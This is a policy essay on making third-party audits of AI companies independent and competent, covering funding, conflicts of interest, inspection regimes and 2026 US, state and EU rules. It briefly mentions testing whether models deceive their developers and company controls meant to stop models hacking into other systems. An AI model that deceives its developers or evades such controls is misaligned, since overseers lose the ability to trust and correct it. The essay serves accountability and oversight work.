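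Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor the regulator has any say, and the factory pays a fixed price. A company can therefore pay for its own audit, as long as it can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

### What AI auditing could copy

Assigning auditors at random would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and about 40 audit firms. Frontier AI has perhaps ten companies to audit and only a handful of qualified assessors, some of whom specialise. If only one group can test whether a model deceives its developers, the assessor for that test can't be chosen at random.

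An outside body could still assign the auditor, at random when several are suitable and by published criteria otherwise. The company should be able to object only for listed reasons, such as a security problem or a conflict of interest. The assignment should probably last about three years, because a new team needs months to understand a frontier AI company. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments when auditors take time to learn a client's business.

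Paying auditors a fixed fee from a central pool works with any number of companies, but the fee has to cover the cost of the work. A company that buys a supposedly deep audit for $50,000 is probably paying too little for the work to be done properly, as Gujarat's factories did at $200.

Repeat checks are easy to adapt to AI audits, because even a single audit contains many findings. A second team could rerun 200 of the auditor's 1,000 test conversations and re-examine 40 of its 200 flagged cases. If the auditor had misreported 10 of the 200 flagged cases, the second team would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The second team should work quickly and use a saved copy of the tested version, since otherwise the auditor could blame any difference on an update.

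Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. It suits measurements with a right answer, such as how long a flagged item waited for review. But if a bonus depended on whether two teams agreed that a model's risk was "low", each team would have a reason to guess what the other would say.

The whole Gujarat system would work better for consumer AI apps than for frontier developers. There are hundreds of chatbots and tutoring apps, and many more firms could learn to test them than could learn to test frontier models.

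### The warning from credit ratings

A borrower that wants a credit rating usually chooses the agency and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages could show a deal to several agencies, compare their provisional grades and pay only for the ratings they used. A strict agency could lose most of its fee. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies had also badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, so shopping for ratings wasn't the only cause.

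Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that separate the effect of money from honest mistakes. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, within one credit rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the borrower and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

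Competition among raters doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the period when a third agency, Fitch, was taking market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons, but one would expect this pattern if borrowers could take their business elsewhere. Training more people to audit AI products could have the same effect if companies are free to pick the most lenient auditor.

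Investors paid for credit ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began charging borrowers instead. Economists haven't settled why, but photocopiers probably contributed, because one subscriber could copy the ratings for everyone else. The collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 also made investors nervous, so borrowers became more willing to pay for ratings to reassure investors. From 1975, US financial rules relied more formally on ratings from recognised agencies, which gave borrowers another reason to buy them.

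Having investors pay creates its own conflicts of interest. A fund that owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded, and a large fund could threaten to cancel its subscription.

### Other people who could pay

Every payer has interests of its own, and any of them might stop paying.

| Who pays | Who could lean on the auditor | Who might stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Its managers, by threatening to change auditors | The company, after a bad report |
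| Insurers | Insurers that invest in AI companies or want them as customers | Insurers that decide not to cover AI harms |
| A levy on AI companies | The largest companies, by lobbying over the levy or the auditor's remit | Legislators who cut the levy, or members who leave a voluntary scheme |
| Government | Ministers who want AI investment or dislike a particular company | A new government, or one cutting its budget |
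| Philanthropy | Donors with shares in AI companies or strong views about AI | Donors who lose money or interest |
| Buyers | Large customers that have already bought the product | Buyers who can get the results free |

Insurers have the best record as funders. Car insurers pay for IIHS's crash tests, and they save money when fewer people are hurt. Insurers would have less reason to fund tests for harms that rarely lead to a claim, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

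Under a levy, the amount a company pays does not depend on the result of its audit. American public companies already pay a levy that funds the board overseeing their financial auditors. A voluntary levy would be easy to undermine in an industry with so few companies. If 20 companies contributed to a $20 million fund in proportion to revenue, and the largest earned 40% of their combined revenue, it would pay $8 million and could do a lot of damage by threatening to leave. A levy therefore works best when the law sets the formula and no company can opt out.

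Governments can pay for audits without needing any company's goodwill, but their priorities change. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. A multi-year budget would partly protect a government institute from such changes.

Donors can fund work that has no paying customer, which is why so much AI evaluation began with them, but their funding can also end suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable fund resigned and warned that they probably couldn't honour many of their grants.

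Buyers want to know whether a product is safe before they pay for it, so their interests are closer to those of users. A thousand school districts could split the cost of a $1 million audit and pay $1,000 each. But any district could save its $1,000 by waiting for another district to share the report. Photocopiers created the same problem for the rating agencies. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that buys and tests products, relies partly on subscriptions, but it covers thousands of products that its readers want to compare.

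Brundage suggests that buyers and insurers could create demand for audits without funding the auditor directly. Companies could require an audit before buying an AI system, and insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that pass one. He also worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit. That is a danger if buyers only check that a report exists, because the AI company would still choose who writes it.

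### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The institute started with an annual budget of $20 million, according to Duffy. Common Sense Media (2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as its industry-related funders, alongside the Walton Family Foundation and several investors. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, so its wealth depends partly on products that the institute rates.

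The institute gives funders no control over its findings and bars current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations from its board of advisers. The board can still include people who used to work for a funder, and the rule covers advisers, who don't carry out the tests.

The funders argue that independent testing is in everyone's interest. Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation said at the launch that children's use of AI is why "independent evaluation and public accountability matter." The best evidence of the institute's independence is that, within months of its own launch, it rated ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk despite OpenAI's connection to a funder.

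Despite one harsh rating, funders could still have less visible influence, such as on which products the institute tests first or how often it retests a funder's product. The launch announcement also doesn't include the amount each funder gave. If the three industry-related funders together gave $10 million a year, losing them would halve the budget, whereas losing $1 million would have little effect. The institute should publish the amounts, cap each funder's share and ask for several years of funding in advance.

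### METR, Apollo Research and AVERI

METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and compute credits. Donations fund most of its work. Apollo Research charges for evaluations and also promotes a monitoring tool called Watcher on its website. If an AI developer buys Watcher, Apollo should disclose the sale whenever it assesses that developer.

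AVERI's donors include several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though Brundage says none of the current ones are executives. Such people often own shares in their employer, so AVERI would be more convincing if it published the size of these gifts.

Critics think refusing fees doesn't solve the problem. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and asks how people would react if oil companies had the same links to an environmental watchdog. For example, Coefficient Giving, one of AVERI's donors, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He has since moved much of that stake into a charitable vehicle. Bak-Coleman expects such defences and considers them irrelevant, because he is concerned with the funding structure and whether the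 public can trust it.

Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest. METR tells staff to describe a possible conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less. If the conflict is a donor's large AI holdings, many outsiders probably would trust it less. He also points out that AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could fix this by requiring evaluators to publish the AI holdings of anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of their budget.

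METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the rules for accountants, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

These are good reasons to doubt that METR could be the only check on Anthropic, but they don't show that its findings are wrong. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reporting, and readers know about the social ties because METR disclosed them. The point about revocable access is harder to answer because it would apply just as much to an evaluator with no social ties to the industry.

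### Paying for embedded evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter says that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with AI companies or accept any reward that depends on their findings. This allows a fixed fee. But if the company can decline to renew the contract after a bad report, the evaluator's future income depends on its findings even when the fee is fixed.

Anthropic has similar criteria, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it has named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell AI services to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the open letter rules out. Accenture may have useful skills, but its reports on Anthropic will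 deserve less weight than those of a group without such business ties.

Transluce and its staff take no payment for their six-week pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI covers computing, equipment and temporary workspace, and must approve the people Transluce sends. Anthropic likewise supplies equipment and workspace to the six METR employees in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Lending equipment is unlikely to influence anyone, and it helps keep secrets on the company's machines. Mowshowitz is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose work for OpenAI "seems a lot like" contract work.

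Evaluators who take no fee can still lose future work with the company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. An unflattering report in January could make those details harder to negotiate. Transluce has at least promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI declined.

If auditors work without a fee, someone else also has to pay for the audit. Apollo's team of six spent four months on its project at OpenAI, the equivalent of two years of one person's work. At $300,000 a year for salary and overheads, a project of that size costs $600,000. If charities paid, they would be subsidising safety checks for some of the world's richest companies and would have less money for testing products whose makers refuse to cooperate.

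An AI company could pay for its own audit without controlling the money. The example company could deposit $5 million with an independent trustee, who would choose the auditor and pay it $1 million a year for five years. If the company ended the auditor's access in the second year, it wouldn't get any money back, and the trustee would keep paying the same auditor to test the chatbot from outside. Reporting a bad finding would then put almost none of the auditor's fee at risk, so hiding it wouldn't be worth even a 5% chance of the $10 million penalty.

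## Checking that auditors are competent and independent

Even when a client can't use the fee to pressure its auditor, the auditor may be careless, unqualified or too close to the client. The United States created a regulator for financial auditors to address these problems after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid billions of dollars of debt. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

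Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began asking questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

### What changed after Enron

Before Enron's collapse, large American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of the bankruptcy. In July 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or expel them.

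The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board publishes the failings it finds in those audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

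The same law stops an auditor from selling an audit client services such as bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial systems. The auditor can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it. The partner in charge has to hand the client over to another partner after five years. If a member of the audit team leaves to become the client's finance chief, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year.

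### Whether inspections improved audits

The best evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. The two groups had been similar before inspections began, so the inspections are a likely cause of the difference.

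In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once a company's auditor had come under the new system. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, although their trust is only indirect evidence that the audits had improved.

Many audits still lack enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors found this problem in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors choose many audits because those audits look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Insufficient evidence also doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong.

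Auditors can cheat on inspections as well. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and used leaked information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect to improve those files beforehand. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An inspector of AI auditors would need to keep its list of chosen audits strictly secret.

The board's position has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that part. The board now has new leadership, and its 2026 budget is about 9% smaller than the previous one.

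### A similar body for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They chose a non-profit so it could keep pace with the private sector. Until legislators create one, they want AI companies, insurers, investors and charities to fund public studies of how good audits are.

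An inspector from such a body could pick the example chatbot's audit and ask for the file on the one-hour claim. She would repeat 40 of the 200 case checks, find out who drew the sample, and check whether the report left out any request the company had refused. She wouldn't need access to the model, so the inspection would add little risk of a leak.

There may not be enough qualified people to do the audits, let alone inspect them. If ten frontier companies each needed a team of 12 all year, the audits would take 120 people, and inspectors who repeated a fifth of the work would need another 24 from the same small pool. A new inspection body could start by checking conflicts of interest and record-keeping, which experienced financial inspectors could do, and borrow technical specialists to inspect a few audits a year.

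Established firms might also capture the new body and write rules that suit themselves. To limit that risk, the body could cap the seats held by people from AI companies and audit firms, much as Congress limited accountants to two of the PCAOB's five seats. Even well-meant rules can drive auditors out of a market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 law, and that these firms had tended to do worse work than those that stayed. The market could manage without them, but AI auditing has so few assessors that it would suffer if paperwork drove out even three or four good ones.

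The third objection is that standards could lock in methods that don't yet work well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Business groups have used the same problem to argue against regulating auditors at all. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an early draft of the state's auditor registry was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings.

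That argument is strong against prescribing test methods but weak against rules on conduct. A standard can require auditors to publish their sample sizes and their AI grader's error rate without telling them which grader to use. It can also ban auditors from checking their own work, which will be a bad idea however the technology changes.

The EU's experience shows why standards for auditors should not be delayed. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that the EU's AI Act required evaluations of the riskiest general-purpose models, although no standards existed to promote the quality of those evaluations. Almost two years later, the European Commission was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

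### Standards for certifiers and evaluators

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. It adds to an older standard for certifiers of all management systems. To prevent conflicts of interest, the final draft from ISO (2025) bars a certifier from advising its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also bars the certifier from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The certifier may still teach public courses if it gives only generic information.

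The draft requires the certifier to define the knowledge each job needs, including the relevant kind of AI and the client's industry. Team members need this knowledge only collectively, which is realistic because few people understand both language models and healthcare. The certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with coverage proportional to its clients' revenue.

The published standard includes a clause on access to the client's documents. Under the similar standard for information-security certifiers, the certifier must ask beforehand whether any records are off limits. If a proper audit is impossible without those records, the certifier can't go ahead.

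Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that certifiers follow these rules. They examine a certifier's procedures and staff records, watch some of its audits and return periodically. ISO intends them to use the new standard for these checks. Accreditation makes it harder for an incompetent firm to become a certifier, but the certifier of PIP's breast implants missed the fraud despite having official recognition.

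AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for groups that test models. Its full title, listed in the references of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), describes it as "minimum operating conditions". SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it follows the standard.

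SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it has to say so in its public report. It may take money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses its funding each time. It chooses its own methods and controls its own analysis. The developer can point out confidential business information before publication but can't redact a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

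These terms are much better on access and publication than the individually negotiated contracts that most evaluators used to sign. They are weaker on competence, since none of the five headings in SecureBio's account covers the qualifications of the people doing the work. SecureBio is also describing its own behaviour, whereas an outsider watches some of an accredited certifier's audits. The forum could fix this by having an accreditation body check a few of its members' evaluations each year.

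### The California and Virginia laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its application requirements, criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

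The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are not controlled by the company they assess. An IVO can charge that company market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result. Each IVO must also report annually on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. The deadline applies only to writing the rules, so the first designations could come later.

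SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the system voluntary. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write standards for the audits, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final law gives the state a smaller role, mostly deciding which auditors qualify as IVOs.

AB 1405 has more force because, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit from January 1, 2029 without registering with the same agency. The law covers only audits of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a consumer rater who sends test messages to a chatbot probably doesn't need to register. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates the law's scope by describing it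 as a ban on any unregistered AI audit.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, procedures and any accreditations. It doesn't have to pass a test. Registered auditors must then follow several rules:

- They can't audit a company if they have an interest or relationship likely to impair their independence, or audit work that they designed or ran themselves.
- They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with real responsibility for the subject of the audit.
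- Individual auditors can't seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are working on the audit.
- The report must disclose gaps in the evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, Bak-Coleman's imaginary evaluator couldn't discuss a job at four times his salary during the audit, but he could accept one the week after, so he would have a reason to try to impress the company while auditing it.

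Enforcement under AB 1405 starts with a complaint of misconduct, after which the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The law protects auditors' employees who report violations, which should help because few other people will know about them. But it doesn't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's, so the state may never find out about a lenient report if the auditor and its client are both happy with it.

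The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards. The agency refers any violations by accountants to the state's accountancy board. This avoids duplication, but a large accounting firm and a small research group doing the same audit answer to different regulators.

Virginia has only ordered a study. As introduced, HB 797 would have created a state licence for IVOs (VPAP, 2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead requires a legislative commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. The act took effect on July 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The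 commission's report was due by November 1 but doesn't appear to have been published by early December.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Anyone, but only designated auditors are IVOs | Only registered auditors, for audits tied to state law | No change |
| What is forbidden | IVOs can't take payment that depends on the result | Auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit; using staff who recently ran what they are auditing | Nothing |
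| Who enforces | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, the attorney general, and the accountancy board for accountants | Nobody yet |
| When | Rules due by January 1, 2028 | Registration required from January 1, 2029 | Report due by November 1, 2026 |

### A checklist for judging an auditor

Until these rules take effect, a school or business reading an audit report has to judge the auditor itself. Seven questions cover most of what could go wrong:

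1. What share of the auditor's income comes from the company, its investors or its donors, and does any payment depend on the result?
2. Did the auditor help design or run anything it is now checking?
3. Has anyone on the team worked for the company in the past year, or discussed a job there?
4. Who chose what to examine, and could the auditor widen the scope when it found a problem?
5. Can the auditor publish an unfavourable finding without the company's permission?
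6. What has the auditor got wrong before, and did it publish the corrections?
7. If a careless audit causes harm, who pays, and can they afford to?

The fourth question also covers the auditor's working materials. GovAI warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. If the notes stay on the company's computers, the auditor should at least be able to lock a copy so that the company can't edit or delete it.

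Few auditors publish a record of their errors. SecureBio promises to publish corrections when it discovers a mistake or changes its opinion. A list of corrections is a good sign, since an auditor that reports no errors in 50 audits may not be looking for them. Repeat checks would allow a fairer comparison. If a second team re-examined 400 findings from each of two auditors and overturned 4 from one and 40 from the other, buyers would learn more than from either firm's reputation.

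Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but too much could drive them away. If an auditor earning $1 million a year from a client faces a 2% annual chance of a $50 million claim, the expected cost equals the whole fee. With no liability, the families harmed by a careless audit might have nobody to claim against except the AI company. A sensible compromise is to require auditors to carry insurance, and to cap claims for honest mistakes but not for fraud. The client shouldn't agree to cover the auditor's losses, because that would remove the auditor's reason to be careful.

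SB 813 also covers the company's own liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to the state's standards. A good audit can help the company's defence but doesn't settle the case.

Desai, Schellman's chief executive, is worried about the White House accord of September 29, in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside assessors. She says it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Suppose one company hires a firm that designed its safety controls last year. The company limits the work to two models and can veto the report. That firm fails the second, fourth and fifth questions on the checklist. Another company hires a firm that passes all seven. If Desai is right about the accord, both companies could claim to have kept their promise.

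Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from the minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews that Desai recommends. Her description of the gap is still convincing, because anyone can check it against the published accord. Her remedies need more caution, because compulsory accreditation now could shift work from research groups that are good at testing models to firms that are better at paperwork. Desai herself wants both technical evaluators and assurance professionals involved.

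### The shortage of auditors and the use of AI

Chiodo recommended to Krywko that assessors hire an expert to match every role on the development team. Few can do this, partly because AI companies can usually pay such experts far more. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, and that accreditation come in tiers with endorsements for particular specialities. A group of clinicians could then get an endorsement for testing crisis responses without knowing how to examine a model's parameters.

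AI tools can also do some of the work. If reading documents and transcripts takes 60% of a team's time and an AI tool cuts that by 80%, the total work falls by 48%, and about six people can do the job of 12. But those six still have to interview staff, decide which records to request and judge whether a manager's explanation is believable. AI therefore eases the shortage of people who can read quickly more than the shortage of experienced auditors.

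The auditor could measure how often the tool misses problems by adding 100 fake cases with known problems to the example chatbot's review log before the tool reads it. If the tool finds 90, it misses about 10% of such cases, or between 5% and 18% allowing for sampling error. It could miss a larger share of real problems, because the fakes may be easier to spot.

A bigger worry is that auditors' most capable tools often come from the companies they audit. METR faced this problem at OpenAI, where its analysis agents ran on one of the models it was investigating. A company that supplies the model might also be able to read the auditor's questions and work out what the auditor suspects. If the company withdrew the model halfway through, an audit planned for six people might need 12.

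*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on who controls the computing, data, funding and model access, as well as on the evaluators themselves. By that test, an auditor with no financial ties to OpenAI is still partly dependent on it if the audit can't continue without OpenAI's models.

Auditors can reduce this dependence by using a competing developer's model, although that developer might benefit from a harsh report and must not receive its rival's secrets. For the most sensitive material, running a downloadable model on computers the auditor controls is safer. This model may be less capable, but no AI company can read the questions or switch it off.

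## Making companies submit to audits

Even a qualified, independent and fully funded auditor has nothing to audit if the company refuses it access. Nearly all the work that METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes have done with inside access depended on an AI company's consent.

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to the institute. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The two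 companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that week, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the official reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible aim when models can find security flaws, and nothing in these reports suggests that either company was trying to avoid scrutiny. But the institute still lost its access and had no legal right to demand it back.

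By October 11 the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 included findings from the AI Security Institute, which suggests that the institute was seeing at least one company's models early again. On December 1 the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it ran the models with their cyber safeguards turned off. Ordinary customers can't do that, so OpenAI must have helped.

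The interruption was short, but three models came out during it, and a tester who gets access after a launch can't delay it. Parliament could require companies to submit models to the institute before selling them in Britain. Even then, an American company whose government told it to wait would probably launch later in Britain. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position because they have no government to argue for them.

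### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

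webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
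3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The fourth layer is useful because an auditor who finds that reviewers are closing flags without reading them can report this to directors, instead of relying on the managers responsible for the reviewers.

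Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room to turn the commitments into law later.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has replaced xAI on the list of companies. The commitments are still voluntary,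 and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

The auditor starts a month before the company must have any standards to audit against. The board committee may meet only four weeks after the auditor starts, but even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes between a few weeks and a few months. Unless the company already works with an evaluator, its directors will probably have only a contract and a plan to review.

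Stan also points out that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the report in 2029 and still have met every deadline. The accord doesn't require the company to publish anything, give the auditor any particular access or wait for the findings before releasing a model. Desai also wants reports to state their scope, limitations and material findings. Setting a date for the first report and requiring companies to publish a summary would improve the accord more than adding another layer of controls.

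Trump said on the day of the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could set the missing dates, but it would need a way to penalise companies that ignored them.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois went further than the White House on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

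The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which train models using exceptionally large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. It covers them if they develop, deploy or operate such a model in Illinois, even if most of the work happens elsewhere, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. Almost any company that offers a frontier model to the American public will therefore meet the geographical test.

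Each of these companies must publish and annually update a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must also address risks from models the company uses only internally, which is valuable because outside testers rarely see those models. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping, and publishing the results.

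The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2027, companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The government supplier Carahsoft lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state attorney general can seek these penalties, but members of the public can't sue under the law.

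A $1 million penalty is about what an audit at the second assurance level costs. If skipping an audit counted as one violation, a company could save money the first time by paying the fine. The fine for a second skipped audit could be $3 million, which is still small for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Bad publicity and the attention of other regulators are probably stronger reasons to comply.

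A larger weakness is that the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, and such frameworks are often too vague to audit. A company that promises only to "consider" a test result can ignore the result and still pass. Illinois does at least require the framework to cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity.

The law also does little for the users of the example chatbot. A company with 2 million users is unlikely to earn $500 million a year. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk partly as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The California law on which Illinois based much of its own requires those deaths or injuries to come from a single incident. A crisis filter that failed teenagers in separate incidents would not count, even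 if it failed more than 50 of them.

### External evaluation under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which generally does.

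OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory must bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, it must count the lack of outside evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

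The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce. A company might publish a call for evaluators with requirements that almost nobody can meet, wait 20 days and proceed without one. The Commission should ask to see the call, the applications and the reasons for rejecting each one.

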